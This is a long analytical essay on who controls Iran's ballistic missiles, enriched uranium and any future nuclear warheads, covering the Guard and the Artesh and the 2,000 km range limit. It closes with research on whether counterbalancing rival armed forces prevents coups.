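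The formal chain of command may reveal little about who controls the missiles. In June 2025 Israel killed the chief of the General Staff, Mohammad Bagheri, who came from the Guard. His successor, Abdolrahim Mousavi, came from the Artesh and for about eight months held the country's most senior military post, above the commander of the Guard. Kamran Bokhari, an analyst interviewed by Newsweek, thinks Khamenei had begun to build up the Artesh as a counterweight to an increasingly powerful Guard. He may be right, but the appointment would have been fairly safe if the General Staff had no role in launches. Mousavi and Nasirzadeh both died in the 2026 war, and men from the Guard replaced them.

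### Is there a lock?

Some nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a device that prevents their use without the right code. If Iran ever built a bomb, Eisenstadt would not be surprised if it neglected to fit one. British nuclear bombs reportedly had no built-in safeguards of this kind until the 1990s or later.

There seems to be no public evidence that Iran's conventional missiles have code locks. They may still have them, but there are good reasons to doubt it. One unauthorised conventional missile could start a war, but it couldn't destroy a city. A lock would also prevent a crew from firing if its code didn't arrive, even with enemy aircraft closing in on its tunnel.

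If the missiles have no code locks, the Leader depends on people and procedures to control them. Senior officers can choose loyal crews, store fuel or warheads apart from the missiles, and require several people to cooperate in a launch. Solid fuel weakens the safeguard of separate storage because it can't be removed from the missile. The Khorramshahr-4's storable propellants also weaken it if crews keep the missile fuelled. The closest thing to an external lock in the programme's history was Gaddafi's power to withdraw the Libyans who launched the first Scuds.

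### The 2,000 km limit

It is hard to tell whether the Guard obeys the Supreme Leader on missiles, because outsiders rarely see an order that it would have preferred to refuse. The closest example is the limit on missile range. In November 2015 the chief of staff, Hassan Firouzabadi, named 2,000 km as one of two restrictions on the missile programme, according to MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media. In October 2017 the Guard's commander, Mohammad Ali Jafari, said that the limit followed the Supreme Leader's policy and that Iran was capable of exceeding it. Khamenei said in 2021 that he had imposed the limit over the protests of military figures, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Missile Cap Died With Khamenei, Putting Europe Within Reach*.

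A deputy defence minister, Mahdi Farahi, gave the same account, saying that the ministry could make longer-range missiles but held back on Khamenei's orders, according to Eurasia Review's *Iran Claims Missiles Range Deliberately Confined to 2,000 Km*. Both sets of builders publicly accepted a restriction that some officers disliked, which is better evidence of the Leader's control than a general promise of loyalty would be.

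But the limit asked little of the Guard. Jafari pointed out that American forces and interests in the region were already within 2,000 km, and so is Israel. Iranian officers described the limit as a signal to Europe that it was not a target, and the signal was more convincing if it came from the Leader. The Guard also had ways to prepare for a longer range without openly breaking the rule:

- Nothing in the order seemed to cover satellite launchers, as Davenport (2017), in *Iran's Leader Sets Missile Range Limit*, observed. Lair cites modelling by two colleagues in which a Ghaem-100 with a one-tonne warhead in place of its third stage would fly about 4,300 km. The conversion would still require a new guidance system and a heat shield.
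- The Khorramshahr has an unusually heavy warhead. A missile carrying less weight reaches a higher speed before its fuel runs out, and so it flies further. Iran announced a range of 2,000 km and a payload of up to 1,800 kg, which led outside experts to conclude that a lighter warhead would take the missile well past the limit.

Iran Times (2021) reported that Hajizadeh, the commander of the Aerospace Force, had also said in January 2021 that the limit was not a permanent policy. So Khamenei seems to have controlled what Iran declared and tested, but either he had less control over what its engineers made possible or he was content to let them keep the option open.

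The June 2025 war gave the Guard a practical reason to want more range. Israeli jets were attacking launchers in western Iran, so crews gradually moved their launches east, further from Israel, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. That October Mohammad Jafar Asadi, a general at the Khatam ol Anbia headquarters, said that Iran's missiles "will reach the range that they need to". A member of parliament's national security committee went further, saying that Khamenei had removed the limit on range, according to Iran International's *Khamenei lifted all limits on missile range, senior Iranian MP says* (2025). He put the old limit at 2,200 km rather than 2,000 km, so he may not have known the details well. On 5 March 2026, days after Khamenei's death, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still told an American broadcaster that Iran intentionally kept its missiles below 2,000 km, as Janes noted.

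On 20 March Iran fired two ballistic missiles at Diego Garcia, a joint American and British base in the Indian Ocean about 3,800 km away. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, American officials told the Wall Street Journal about the launch and the British government confirmed it, but Iran called it a false-flag operation. One missile failed in flight. An American destroyer fired an interceptor at the other, and neither missile hit the base.

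Markus Schiller, a rocket specialist at SIPRI, considers the Khorramshahr the obvious candidate. It could just cover the distance with a very light warhead, which would do little damage to an airfield. Israel's chief of staff said the missile had two stages, which would rule out the single-stage Khorramshahr and suggest a converted satellite launcher. Schiller suggests that this report could still fit the Khorramshahr, because its warhead separates in flight and the Americans would have tracked two objects.

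It is unclear who gave the order. Mojtaba Khamenei had been Supreme Leader for 12 days and had not appeared in public. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst quoted by RFE/RL, connects the attack to the Guard's growing dominance. According to Lair, Ali Khamenei had apparently lifted the limit himself in October. If so, the Guard already had permission; otherwise, the limit lasted less than three weeks after his death. The October statements make outright defiance less likely, but they are only one general's vague remark and one politician's claim.

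By November the Guard no longer claimed to keep the limit. Its spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, told reporters, "That restriction has been lifted for us", according to Dunya News' *Iran says it has lifted its self-imposed limit on missile ranges* (2026), an Associated Press story. His wording implies that somebody above the Guard had lifted it. A few days earlier Mojtaba Khamenei had warned that Iran's response to any threat would have no geographical limits, and Press TV's *Beyond 2,000 km* (2026) presented longer-range missiles as a way to fulfil his call. The Guard still attributes its missile policy to the Leader, but it would do so whether he made the decision or merely approved it afterwards.

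### What the Artesh has

The Artesh controls some short-range missiles and rockets, and its ground force has been improving those with ranges below 500 km. It also has its own long-range attack drones, the Arash series, which it launched in both wars. Shahryar Pasandideh, a security analyst, told Newsweek that observers had documented Artesh drones in use against Israel and across the region.

The Artesh is clearly stronger than the Guard in the air, though its planes are old and often unfit to fly. Eisenstadt wrote in 2024 that the Guard's only fighter-bomber was the Su-22, while the Artesh had F-4s, F-14s and Su-24s, which were better aircraft. The Artesh also controls most of the country's air defences, although the Guard's Aerospace Force has its own missiles and radars.

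| Weapon | Approximate range | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles and rockets | Under 500 km | Both |
| Shahab-3 ballistic missile | 1,300 km | Guard |
| Fattah-1 ballistic missile | 1,400 km | Guard |
| Emad ballistic missile | 1,700 km | Guard |
| Ghadr ballistic missile | 1,950 km | Guard |
| Sejjil ballistic missile | 2,000 km | Guard |
| Khorramshahr-4 ballistic missile | 2,000 km declared; perhaps 3,800 km with a very light warhead | Guard |
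| Shahed attack drones | Up to about 2,000 km | Mostly Guard |
| Arash attack drones | At least 1,000 km | Artesh |
| F-4, F-5, F-14 and Su-24 aircraft | Varies with load | Artesh |
| Su-22 aircraft | Varies with load | Guard |

The Guard therefore has a monopoly on long-range ballistic missiles, but not on every weapon that can reach Israel. A drone takes hours to get there and carries a small warhead, while a ballistic missile arrives in minutes with a much larger one.

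The Artesh also still flies the F-4 and the F-5, the types of aircraft the Nojeh plotters planned to use to bomb Khomeini's house. If Iran's leaders had feared only an attack on Tehran, they would have had more reason to take away those planes than to deny the Artesh a missile designed to hit Israel.

### How many missiles are left?

Estimates of Iran's arsenal differ partly because they count different things. According to Alma's overview of Iran's missile types, Israel's army believed that Iran had about 3,000 ballistic missiles before the June 2025 war and about 2,500 in February 2026, after months of rebuilding. It is unclear whether the later figure covers the whole arsenal or only the missiles that can reach Israel. *Iran's Firepower Has Almost Run Out* (2026), an assessment by the American research group JINSA from early in the 2026 war, used a starting estimate of about 2,000 medium-range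 missiles and 400 launchers.

JINSA calculated that Iran had already lost 75 percent of its launchers and forecast that only 40 to 340 medium-range missiles would remain by 7 March. Later estimates make that forecast look far too low. By late May, FDD (2026), another Washington research group, thought Iran might have lost a third to half of its missiles and about half of its launchers. Unnamed American officials had told the New York Times that Iran still had about 70 percent of its missiles, a figure other officials disputed in public.

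The latest American intelligence estimate, from November 2026, is that Iran has between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. The officials who described it to the Wall Street Journal said they had low confidence in the number, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). A Western official told Bloomberg that Iran has at least 1,700.

i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) reports the same American estimate as about half of what Iran had before the war. That would put the pre-war total at 3,000 to 5,000, well above Israel's figure of 2,500 for February. The Americans are probably including short-range missiles that can hit the Gulf states but not Israel. Anyone who sets Israel's 2,500 in February beside the American upper figure of 2,500 in November could wrongly conclude that Iran had lost nothing.

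Launchers are harder to count. If Iran began the 2026 war with 400 launchers and lost half, it had about 200 left in May. But FDD cautions that it is unknown what share of the launchers and missiles was destroyed rather than damaged or cut off. Iran can repair or dig out some of those that were not destroyed. If it also builds 50 missiles a month, it can add about 600 in a year.

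## Who controls the programmes that could lead to a nuclear weapon?

Several bodies share the work that could give Iran a nuclear weapon, and the Guard runs only part of it. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a civilian agency, enriches uranium. The defence ministry ran the country's one known attempt to design a bomb, although a Guard officer led it. The Guard protects the nuclear sites and operates the missiles that would carry a warhead. Iran has no nuclear weapon, but if it built one, the Guard would probably hold it.

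The main parts of a nuclear missile are the uranium or plutonium, a device that makes it explode, a re-entry vehicle and the missile itself. The re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant nose section that brings the warhead back through the atmosphere.

### The Atomic Energy Organization

Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Most of this work is done before the uranium reaches 60 percent. For every 140 atoms of natural uranium, the centrifuges must remove about 138 heavier atoms to reach 60 percent, and then only about half an atom more, on average, to reach 90 percent. Iran had several hundred kilograms of 60 percent uranium when Israel attacked in June 2025.

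The head of the Atomic Energy Organization is one of Iran's vice-presidents, so enrichment formally belongs to the elected government. Most of the staff are civilian scientists and engineers, but the organization has close ties to the defence industry. Mohammad Eslami, who became its head in 2021, had earlier run a research and training institute for the defence industries. The UN Security Council had sanctioned him in 2008 over sensitive nuclear work. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, lists Malek Ashtar University, which belongs to the defence ministry, among the universities that support research on centrifuge rotors and uranium metallurgy.

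The Atomic Energy Organization also deals with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the agency, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. Iran built one of them, the Fordow enrichment plant, in secret inside a mountain near Qom. In 2009 American officials said that the plant was on a Guard base but that the Atomic Energy Organization managed it, so the Guard could control the site of an enrichment plant without operating the plant itself.

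The Guard can also influence enrichment without running the Atomic Energy Organization, because its officers can make a foreign minister retreat. In April 2026 Foreign Minister Araghchi signalled that Iran could be flexible about enrichment in its talks with the United States. Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, a former Guard commander who had recently become secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, apparently complained to the Guard about him, according to Andreas Krieg of King's College London.

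### The Amad Plan and SPND

Iran started the Amad Plan, a crash programme to build nuclear weapons, in the late 1990s because it feared that Iraq might be rebuilding its own nuclear programme. According to Eisenstadt, the plan was to have a first weapon by late 2002 and five missile warheads by early 2003, one of them for a possible underground test. Iran was also building plants at Natanz and Arak that could have produced enough uranium and plutonium for 25 to 30 weapons a year, so the five may have been only the first batch. The project soon fell behind schedule. Its exposure in 2002 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 persuaded Iran's leaders to halt most of the work.

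Shortly before the state handed the Shahab-3 missile to the Guard in July 2003, the defence ministry was designing a nuclear device to fit inside the missile's re-entry vehicle. The device was to be a sphere about 56 cm across, in which ordinary explosives would squeeze a core of weapons-grade uranium.

An IAEA report of November 2011 describes the re-entry vehicle work, known in the Iranian documents as Project 111. Engineers studied how to fit a new spherical payload inside the Shahab-3's nose. They modelled at least 14 versions of the payload chamber on computers to see how each would withstand the stresses of flight. The IAEA accepted that such studies could be relevant to a non-nuclear payload but considered them highly relevant to a nuclear one. Iran denied carrying out the studies and argued that electronic documents were easy to fabricate.

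In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It found that some activities had continued afterwards, but saw no credible sign of any after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The project looked more advanced after Israel's intelligence service stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Eisenstadt writes that Iran had apparently designed and tested most of the major components by 2003. But David Albright, a physicist who has studied the archive, thinks Iran may still have had work to do on the trigger, on the neutron source that starts the chain reaction, and on casting and machining the core. The Israelis took only about a fifth of the archive, so the rest could support either view.

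The defence ministry administered the Amad Plan. Its leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was a Guard brigadier general, and many of his subordinates were Guard officers too. The Supreme Council for Advanced Technologies, founded in 1998, oversaw the work and reported regularly to Khamenei. Eisenstadt lists the council's reported members as the president, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, the defence minister, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization and possibly the foreign minister. Guard officers did much of the work on the bomb, but if this list is complete, their commander had no seat on the council that supervised it.

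In 2011 Fakhrizadeh founded SPND, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, and he led it until Israel killed him in 2020. The defence ministry also controls SPND, whose staff have included Guard personnel and a number of Amad Plan veterans. In mid-2024 American and Israeli officials told journalists that Iran had recently done computer modelling and metallurgical research that could be related to weapons.

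Eisenstadt infers from Fakhrizadeh's rank and staff that the Guard would probably have operational control of a nuclear arsenal. That seems like weak evidence. An officer who works for a ministry uses the ministry's money and laboratories, and his rank doesn't entitle his old service to what he builds. The Guard's custody of the missiles is a better reason to expect it to get the warheads.

### The Guard's nuclear protection corps

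In 2022 the Guard created a Nuclear Protection and Security Corps under Brigadier General Ahmad Haghtalab. Iran had good reason to want one, because Israeli teams had killed its senior nuclear scientists, saboteurs had damaged its most important plants, and Israel had stolen its nuclear archive.

The Guard certainly has a role here, since the corps that protects the nuclear sites is one of its units, but that role is limited. The corps can stop the Atomic Energy Organization's staff from taking uranium out, or let them do it quietly. Its members can't operate the centrifuges or turn uranium gas into a metal core, so a Guard commander who seized an enrichment site would still need its engineers.

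In April 2024 Haghtalab also warned publicly that Iran might reverse its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened to attack its nuclear centres. This was an unusual statement from a head of site security, and it could mean that the Guard was pressing Khamenei to build a bomb. But Kamal Kharazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said something similar in May, which makes it more likely that Khamenei had approved the message.

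Some accounts give the Guard a larger role in protecting the sites. The Cipher Brief, for example, credits "the IRGC's Passive Defense Organization" with hardening and camouflaging them since the early 2010s. That organization formally belongs to the Armed Forces General Staff, although a Guard general led it for many years. Guard officers run so many Iranian institutions that it's easy to mistake one of these for part of the Guard.

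### The Guard's space launchers

The Guard announces its own space launches. It put its first satellite into orbit in April 2020 on a rocket called the Qased, and later began using the more powerful Ghaem-100. Iran also has a civilian space agency, and the defence ministry builds a separate launcher, the Simorgh.

These satellite launchers could help Iran develop a missile with a much longer range, but they don't need to bring anything back through the atmosphere. A warhead has to re-enter at several kilometres per second without burning up, and the further a missile flies, the faster and hotter its warhead returns. The Shahab-3 studies dealt with a flight of about 1,300 km, so a warhead for a missile with three times that range would need a better heat shield. The Guard has the rocket motors for such a missile, but the ministry's engineers did Iran's known work on fitting a nuclear warhead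 into a re-entry vehicle.

### Where is the enriched uranium?

On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its measure for one weapon, so Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further.

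No inspector has measured the uranium stock since. *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express, reported that in February 2026 the IAEA identified for the first time where some of it had been stored, in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite photographs showed vehicles regularly coming and going near the entrance. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that they had been illegally attacked. At the time, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the uranium had survived, ThePrint reported.

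The second war began on 28 February. In its June report, the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the uranium stockpile. It had been able to inspect only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. That same month, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the access points to the uranium. American intelligence sources thought this would complicate any attempt to remove or destroy the uranium, and might let Iran claim that it couldn't reach it either.

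In November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, but diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network at Isfahan. If so, Iran may have put centrifuges close to the uranium they would enrich. The IAEA also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has.

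On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The same month Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guard when it acquired its first missiles, declared that "not a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country (The Jerusalem Post, *IRGC to retaliate against US, keep all nuclear material says Rezaei*). Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) describes Rezaei as one of the reactionary old guard in the security team that Mojtaba Khamenei reshuffled in August.

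The Guard probably protects the uranium, but the evidence is indirect. Before the 2025 strikes, 19FortyFive, an American defence site, stated that the Guard controlled the stockpile, but it gave no basis for the claim. The protection corps is better evidence, since its job includes guarding the Isfahan site. The Atomic Energy Organization may still keep the records and supply the people who know how to handle the material safely. Rezaei's statement shows that a prominent Guard veteran expects to be heard on what happens to the uranium, but he could have said the same whoever guarded the tunnels.

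Burying the uranium makes it harder to steal quickly. The stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent weighs less than half a tonne, so a few trucks could carry it away from an open site. If the tunnels really are blocked and mined, American commandos or a rebellious Guard unit would need a long time to reach it. But whoever holds the area would have that time, unless satellites spotted the digging and another attack followed.

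If the Guard does hold the uranium, the material's security depends heavily on the force staying united. The NESA Center's *Iran After a Powerful Supreme Leader* (2026), a paper from a Pentagon institute, concludes that, of several ways the regime might end, a revolutionary collapse would carry the most severe risks of nuclear insecurity and proliferation. It argues that the Guard's deep reach into Iranian institutions makes the state less likely to break apart, though weakened command and local disorder are plausible.

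### Who would hold the warheads?

*Command and Control in a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2013), which Shahram Chubin wrote for the French research institute Ifri, begins with two conflicting needs. Iran would want to disperse its weapons and decentralise command over them so that they could survive a strike by an enemy such as Israel. It would also need to prevent unauthorised use, which became a greater concern as the Guard gained influence over security policy, but dispersal and decentralisation would make the weapons harder for the Leader to control.

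Bar and Brosh (2011), in a working paper for Israel's Herzliya Conference, expected the Guard to store, move and assemble any Iranian nuclear weapons, and to launch them on orders. They expected the regime to keep launch authority centralised because its factions don't trust one another. The Leader already had clerical representatives in military units who could carry his orders to the nuclear crews, bypassing the generals.

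The paper treated President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as the Guard's political spearhead and doubted that Khamenei would have the final word, but the Guard sided with Khamenei when the two men fell out in 2011. The paper's argument about information holds up better. If the Leader learns about an attack only from Guard officers, he can have sole authority to launch and still make the decision they want.

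Eisenstadt describes three postures Iran could choose, differing in how close the weapons are to being ready. The table adds who would probably hold each part, inferred from what each body does today.

| Posture | Uranium cores | Rest of the warhead | Missiles | What unauthorised use would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassembled | Atomic Energy Organization or a special unit, with the Guard outside | Defence ministry or Guard | Guard | Cooperation between several bodies, or a seizure by force |
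| Mixed | Some in storage, some already in the Guard's weapons | Divided in the same way | Guard | For the ready weapons, only a disloyal crew or commander |
| Assembled | Guard | Guard | Guard | A disloyal crew or commander, unless the weapons have locks |

Keeping the weapons unassembled would best protect the Leader from the Guard. The Aerospace Force would have missiles but nothing nuclear to put on them until someone delivered the cores. Eisenstadt notes that India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons unassembled and apart from their delivery systems for many years. He adds that unassembled weapons would be easier to secure against saboteurs and would look less provocative. They would also let Iran claim that it had built only components and so had not broken the treaty that bans it from making nuclear weapons.

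The protection would be weaker if the Guard also held the cores. Two Guard units with separate commanders could still check each other, but both would answer to the same general. The division would restrain the Guard itself only if someone outside it held a part that it couldn't easily seize, but the Guard's own protection corps probably guards the storeroom.

With a mixed force, Iran would keep a few weapons assembled, at different levels of readiness, and the rest in pieces. Some of the assembled warheads might be stored apart from their missiles. This would limit how many weapons a rogue commander could use, but one would be enough to start a nuclear war, so the Leader would have to choose the crews of the ready weapons very carefully.

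Eisenstadt expects him to rely on family and personal ties, as Iran has done for other sensitive work. In 1991, when agents murdered Shapour Bakhtiar, the exile who had financed the Nojeh plot, the men in supporting roles included a grandnephew of Khomeini and a grandnephew of Rafsanjani. Quinlivan found the same use of special loyalties in Arab regimes, but the scale here is much smaller because a country with ten warheads needs only a few hundred trustworthy people.

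If Iran kept its weapons assembled, the Guard would have custody of everything, and the Leader would keep only his authority to order their use. Eisenstadt worries that hardliners in the Guard could use a weapon without permission, especially if Iran neglected locks and other safeguards. But Iran would be able to retaliate quickly, which matters if it expects an attack on its arsenal.

The low share of Iran's missiles that get through Israel's defences would also push Iran towards a larger and readier force. In April 2024 Iran fired 110 to 135 ballistic missiles at Israel, and seven to nine (5 to 8 percent) got through. That October it fired about 200, and more than 39 (around 20 percent) appeared to get through, though Israel may have let some pass to save interceptors. Ten nuclear missiles would on average deliver less than one warhead at the April rate and about two at the October rate.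 An arsenal made from the uranium Iran had in June 2025 might therefore not frighten Israel much unless Iran could fire nearly all of it at once, which would mean giving nearly all of it to missile crews in advance.

Iran's unreliable missiles are another reason for caution. About half of those it fired in April 2024 failed before reaching their targets. Eisenstadt points out that the more nuclear missiles Iran deployed, the more likely some would be to land inside its own borders.

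Eisenstadt thinks the Artesh might eventually get some of the nuclear weapons if Iran built a more varied arsenal, because its aircraft and warships are better suited to long-range delivery than the Guard's. Aircraft and boats could also matter early on. Published Israeli estimates put the time to build a missile warhead at 18 to 24 months, while Iran could probably make a cruder device, for delivery by aircraft or boat, within six. Such a device would not need the Guard's missiles, so custody would depend more on which force the regime trusts, and the regime would probably still choose a Guard boat over an Artesh aircraft for delivery.

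### How the strikes of 2025 and 2026 change the argument

Eisenstadt wrote in 2024 that Iran was very unlikely to give commanders nuclear launch authority in advance, except in the most extreme circumstances. Ali Khamenei's death at the start of the 2026 war then left Iran without a Supreme Leader for eight days. If Iran had owned nuclear weapons that only the Supreme Leader could release, it might have been unable to use them when it most needed to deter further attacks. Bar and Brosh had expected that a nuclear-armed Iran would need a backup system in case its leaders were incapacitated, but they thought the regime might reject one for fear of unauthorised use. Khamenei's death would make it much harder for the regime to reject such a system.

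The 2026 war may also have made Iran's leaders more comfortable with delegation. Mohan (2026), in *Mosaic Defence*, notes that many analysts credit decentralised command with keeping Iran fighting after it lost its Leader and the Guard's commander. This is limited evidence that Iran's leaders would delegate control of nuclear weapons, though. Iran may survive the consequences if a local commander fires a conventional missile by mistake, but it may not if the missile is nuclear, since Israel has perhaps 90 nuclear warheads.

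The strikes also make it riskier to store a weapon's uranium core apart from its missile. In June 2025 Israeli aircraft trapped missiles in their tunnels by hitting the entrances. If Iran had stored uranium cores at a separate site, it would have had to truck them to the missiles under the same bombardment. Storing the cores with the missiles would avoid that journey, but it would remove most of the protection against the Guard that separation provides.

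Other effects of the wars favour a small and hidden force. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, so each bomb's worth of uranium is harder to replace. Israel's success in finding Iranian commanders shows how deeply its intelligence services have penetrated the country, and a secret is safer with a few people than with dozens of missile crews. A first Iranian arsenal would therefore probably be small and kept in pieces, mostly by the Guard, with plans to assemble it quickly in a crisis.

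Chubin's concern about unauthorised use assumed a Leader who could enforce his wishes on the Guard. New America, a Washington research group, describes four possible futures for Iran, based on who governs and which nuclear path they choose. It considers the most dangerous to be one in which a dominant Guard actively pursues a bomb. The Guard's senior commanders would then decide Iran's nuclear posture themselves. They would still have a use for locks and separate storage to stop a junior officer from launching on his own, but they would have little reason to leave the cores with a civilian agency as a check on themselves.

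## Does counterbalancing prevent coups in other countries?

Counterbalancing seems to make coups more likely to fail, but it doesn't seem to reduce the number of attempts. The best evidence for both comes from De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and her 2020 book, which extended the work. Other researchers, using different data, have found no effect or nearly the reverse pattern.

These researchers all study how a state divides its soldiers, but none tests whether it matters who holds the missiles. Their results can therefore support the usual explanation for why Iran has a Guard, but they don't show that the same explanation accounts for why the Guard has the Shahab-3.

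### How a rival force could stop a coup

Researchers have proposed two ways that counterbalancing could prevent coups. The first is that rival forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate. Officers of a single army meet constantly without raising suspicion, but the heads of rival forces rarely meet, so a private talk between an army general and the commander of the ruler's guard may attract attention. Plotters who are afraid to approach the guard have to act first and hope that it joins them afterwards.

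The other mechanism is that members of the rival force have their own reasons to fight. Plotters can promise to leave the force intact, but its commanders have reason to doubt that promise. As Emily VanMeter explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the ousted ruler might use the force to start a rebellion, and the new government might disband it.

Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg who reviewed De Bruin's book, would have liked her to set out the costs, benefits and probabilities formally. A very simple version might look like this. Let L be what an officer loses if the coup succeeds, q the amount by which his unit's resistance raises the chance that it fails, and c the cost to him of fighting. He does better to resist when

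q × L > c

Suppose an army officer and a guard officer are equally brave and equally fond of the ruler. Each would lose 3 by fighting a coup, in whatever units he uses to value his life and career, and would raise the coup's chance of failure by 40 percentage points. The army officer expects to keep his rank under the new rulers, so he might lose only 1 if they win. Resisting is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to him, which is less than 3, so he stays in barracks. The guard officer expects prison, so he might lose 10. Resisting is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him, which is more than 3, so he fights.

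De Bruin looked for both mechanisms in sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. She found that resistance, or the threat of it, mattered much more than coordination difficulties. Her cases include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. The cases help show how coups fail, but they don't show how often, because she chose them for study. Worldwide, nearly half of coup attempts succeed.

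The Nojeh plot of 1980 fits her finding fairly well. Its organisers recruited widely across the regular forces, so the plot didn't fail for lack of coordination there. They expected the Guard to fight, which complicated their plan but didn't persuade them to give it up.

### What De Bruin found in the wider data

De Bruin (2021) points out in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who had counterbalanced their armies and stayed in power. Quinlivan's article, which covers three surviving regimes, is an example.

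De Bruin therefore collected data on rulers who fell as well as those who survived. She used more than 2,200 sources, including documents, memoirs and news stories, to build the State Security Forces dataset, which she describes in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021). The dataset covers 375 forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, and records who supervises each force, who serves in it, what equipment it has and where it is deployed.

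A second armed force doesn't necessarily counterbalance the first. In a 2020 interview with Hamilton College, where she teaches, De Bruin gave two requirements. The force must report to the regime separately from the military chain of command, and it must have access to the centres of power that a coup would target. A border guard that reports to the interior minister but is stationed 800 km from the capital meets only the first requirement.

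De Bruin's main result is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This is unlikely to be because those rulers have weak armies, which would be bad at coups in any case. She found that military strength correlated only weakly with counterbalancing and with coup success.

She found no matching fall in the number of attempts. Counterbalancing should deter officers by making a coup more likely to fail, but she argues that it also angers them, because a new force takes money, recruits and prestige that used to be theirs. Some of them decide to act, which may roughly cancel out the deterrent.

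### The danger of creating a new force

Creating a new force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. A ruler who starts one immediately angers his officers, but the force needs time to recruit, train and arm itself before it can protect him. Officers who want to stop it therefore have a reason to act early.

De Bruin compared four governments that took this risk. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Mali's army overthrew Modibo Keita in 1968 after he created a popular militia. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police forces instead, and both stayed in power. Soldiers may resent police less, perhaps because police work looks less like their own.

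The larger dataset partly supports this. New popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New militarised police forces show no statistically significant effect. New presidential guards don't either, so Ghana's experience may not be typical.

It isn't clear which type the early Guard belongs to. It was an ideological volunteer force that patrolled the streets, like a popular militia, but it also protected the new leadership, like a presidential guard. A militia would be expected to provoke the Artesh. The Nojeh plot came the year after Khomeini founded the Guard, and Montazeri's 1985 letter complained about this kind of resentment. But by July 1980 the regime had executed some of the army's officers and dismissed thousands more, which would be enough to explain a plot even without the Guard.

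The statistics have the same problem, because rulers may create new forces when they already expect a coup. New forces would then tend to come before coup attempts even if they did nothing to provoke them. De Bruin prefers the explanation based on resentment but acknowledges that her data can't rule this one out.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (Kyzym 2025) adds to the difficulty by showing that failed coups lead autocrats to counterbalance more. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that have had a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that haven't. In a hypothetical example, if the security forces became more divided by 0.3 points in the first group and by 0.1 in the second, the method would attribute the remaining 0.2 to the failed coup. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect, and used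 Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples.

This could help explain how dictators get away with counterbalancing. The weeks after a failed coup are a good time to do it, because the plotters are in prison and the rest of the army is anxious to look loyal. But if a failed coup can lead to a new force, another attempt may follow for reasons unrelated to that force, since countries that have had coups tend to have more.

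Iran's leaders had similar opportunities in 1979, when mass desertions had left the army unable to oppose the Guard, and in 1980, after the Nojeh plot failed. The regime may have avoided the worst consequences of creating a rival army because the regular army was too weak to retaliate at the time.

Rival forces also carry a risk when they work as intended, because the two sides may go on fighting if some soldiers resist a coup. De Bruin found that coup attempts don't usually lead to civil war but are more likely to when a rival force exists. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the attempt there in 1965, which turned into a civil war. Gasiorowski thought that the Nojeh plotters might also have started a civil war if their air raid had succeeded.

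### The effective number of ground forces

Much of the other research relies on a single number for how far a country has divided its troops. Pilster and Böhmelt, two political scientists, adapted it from a formula for counting political parties. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, define it as

effective number = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

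where each s is one organisation's share of the country's ground-combat personnel. The count includes regular soldiers, paramilitaries and active reserves, but leaves out standing reserves.

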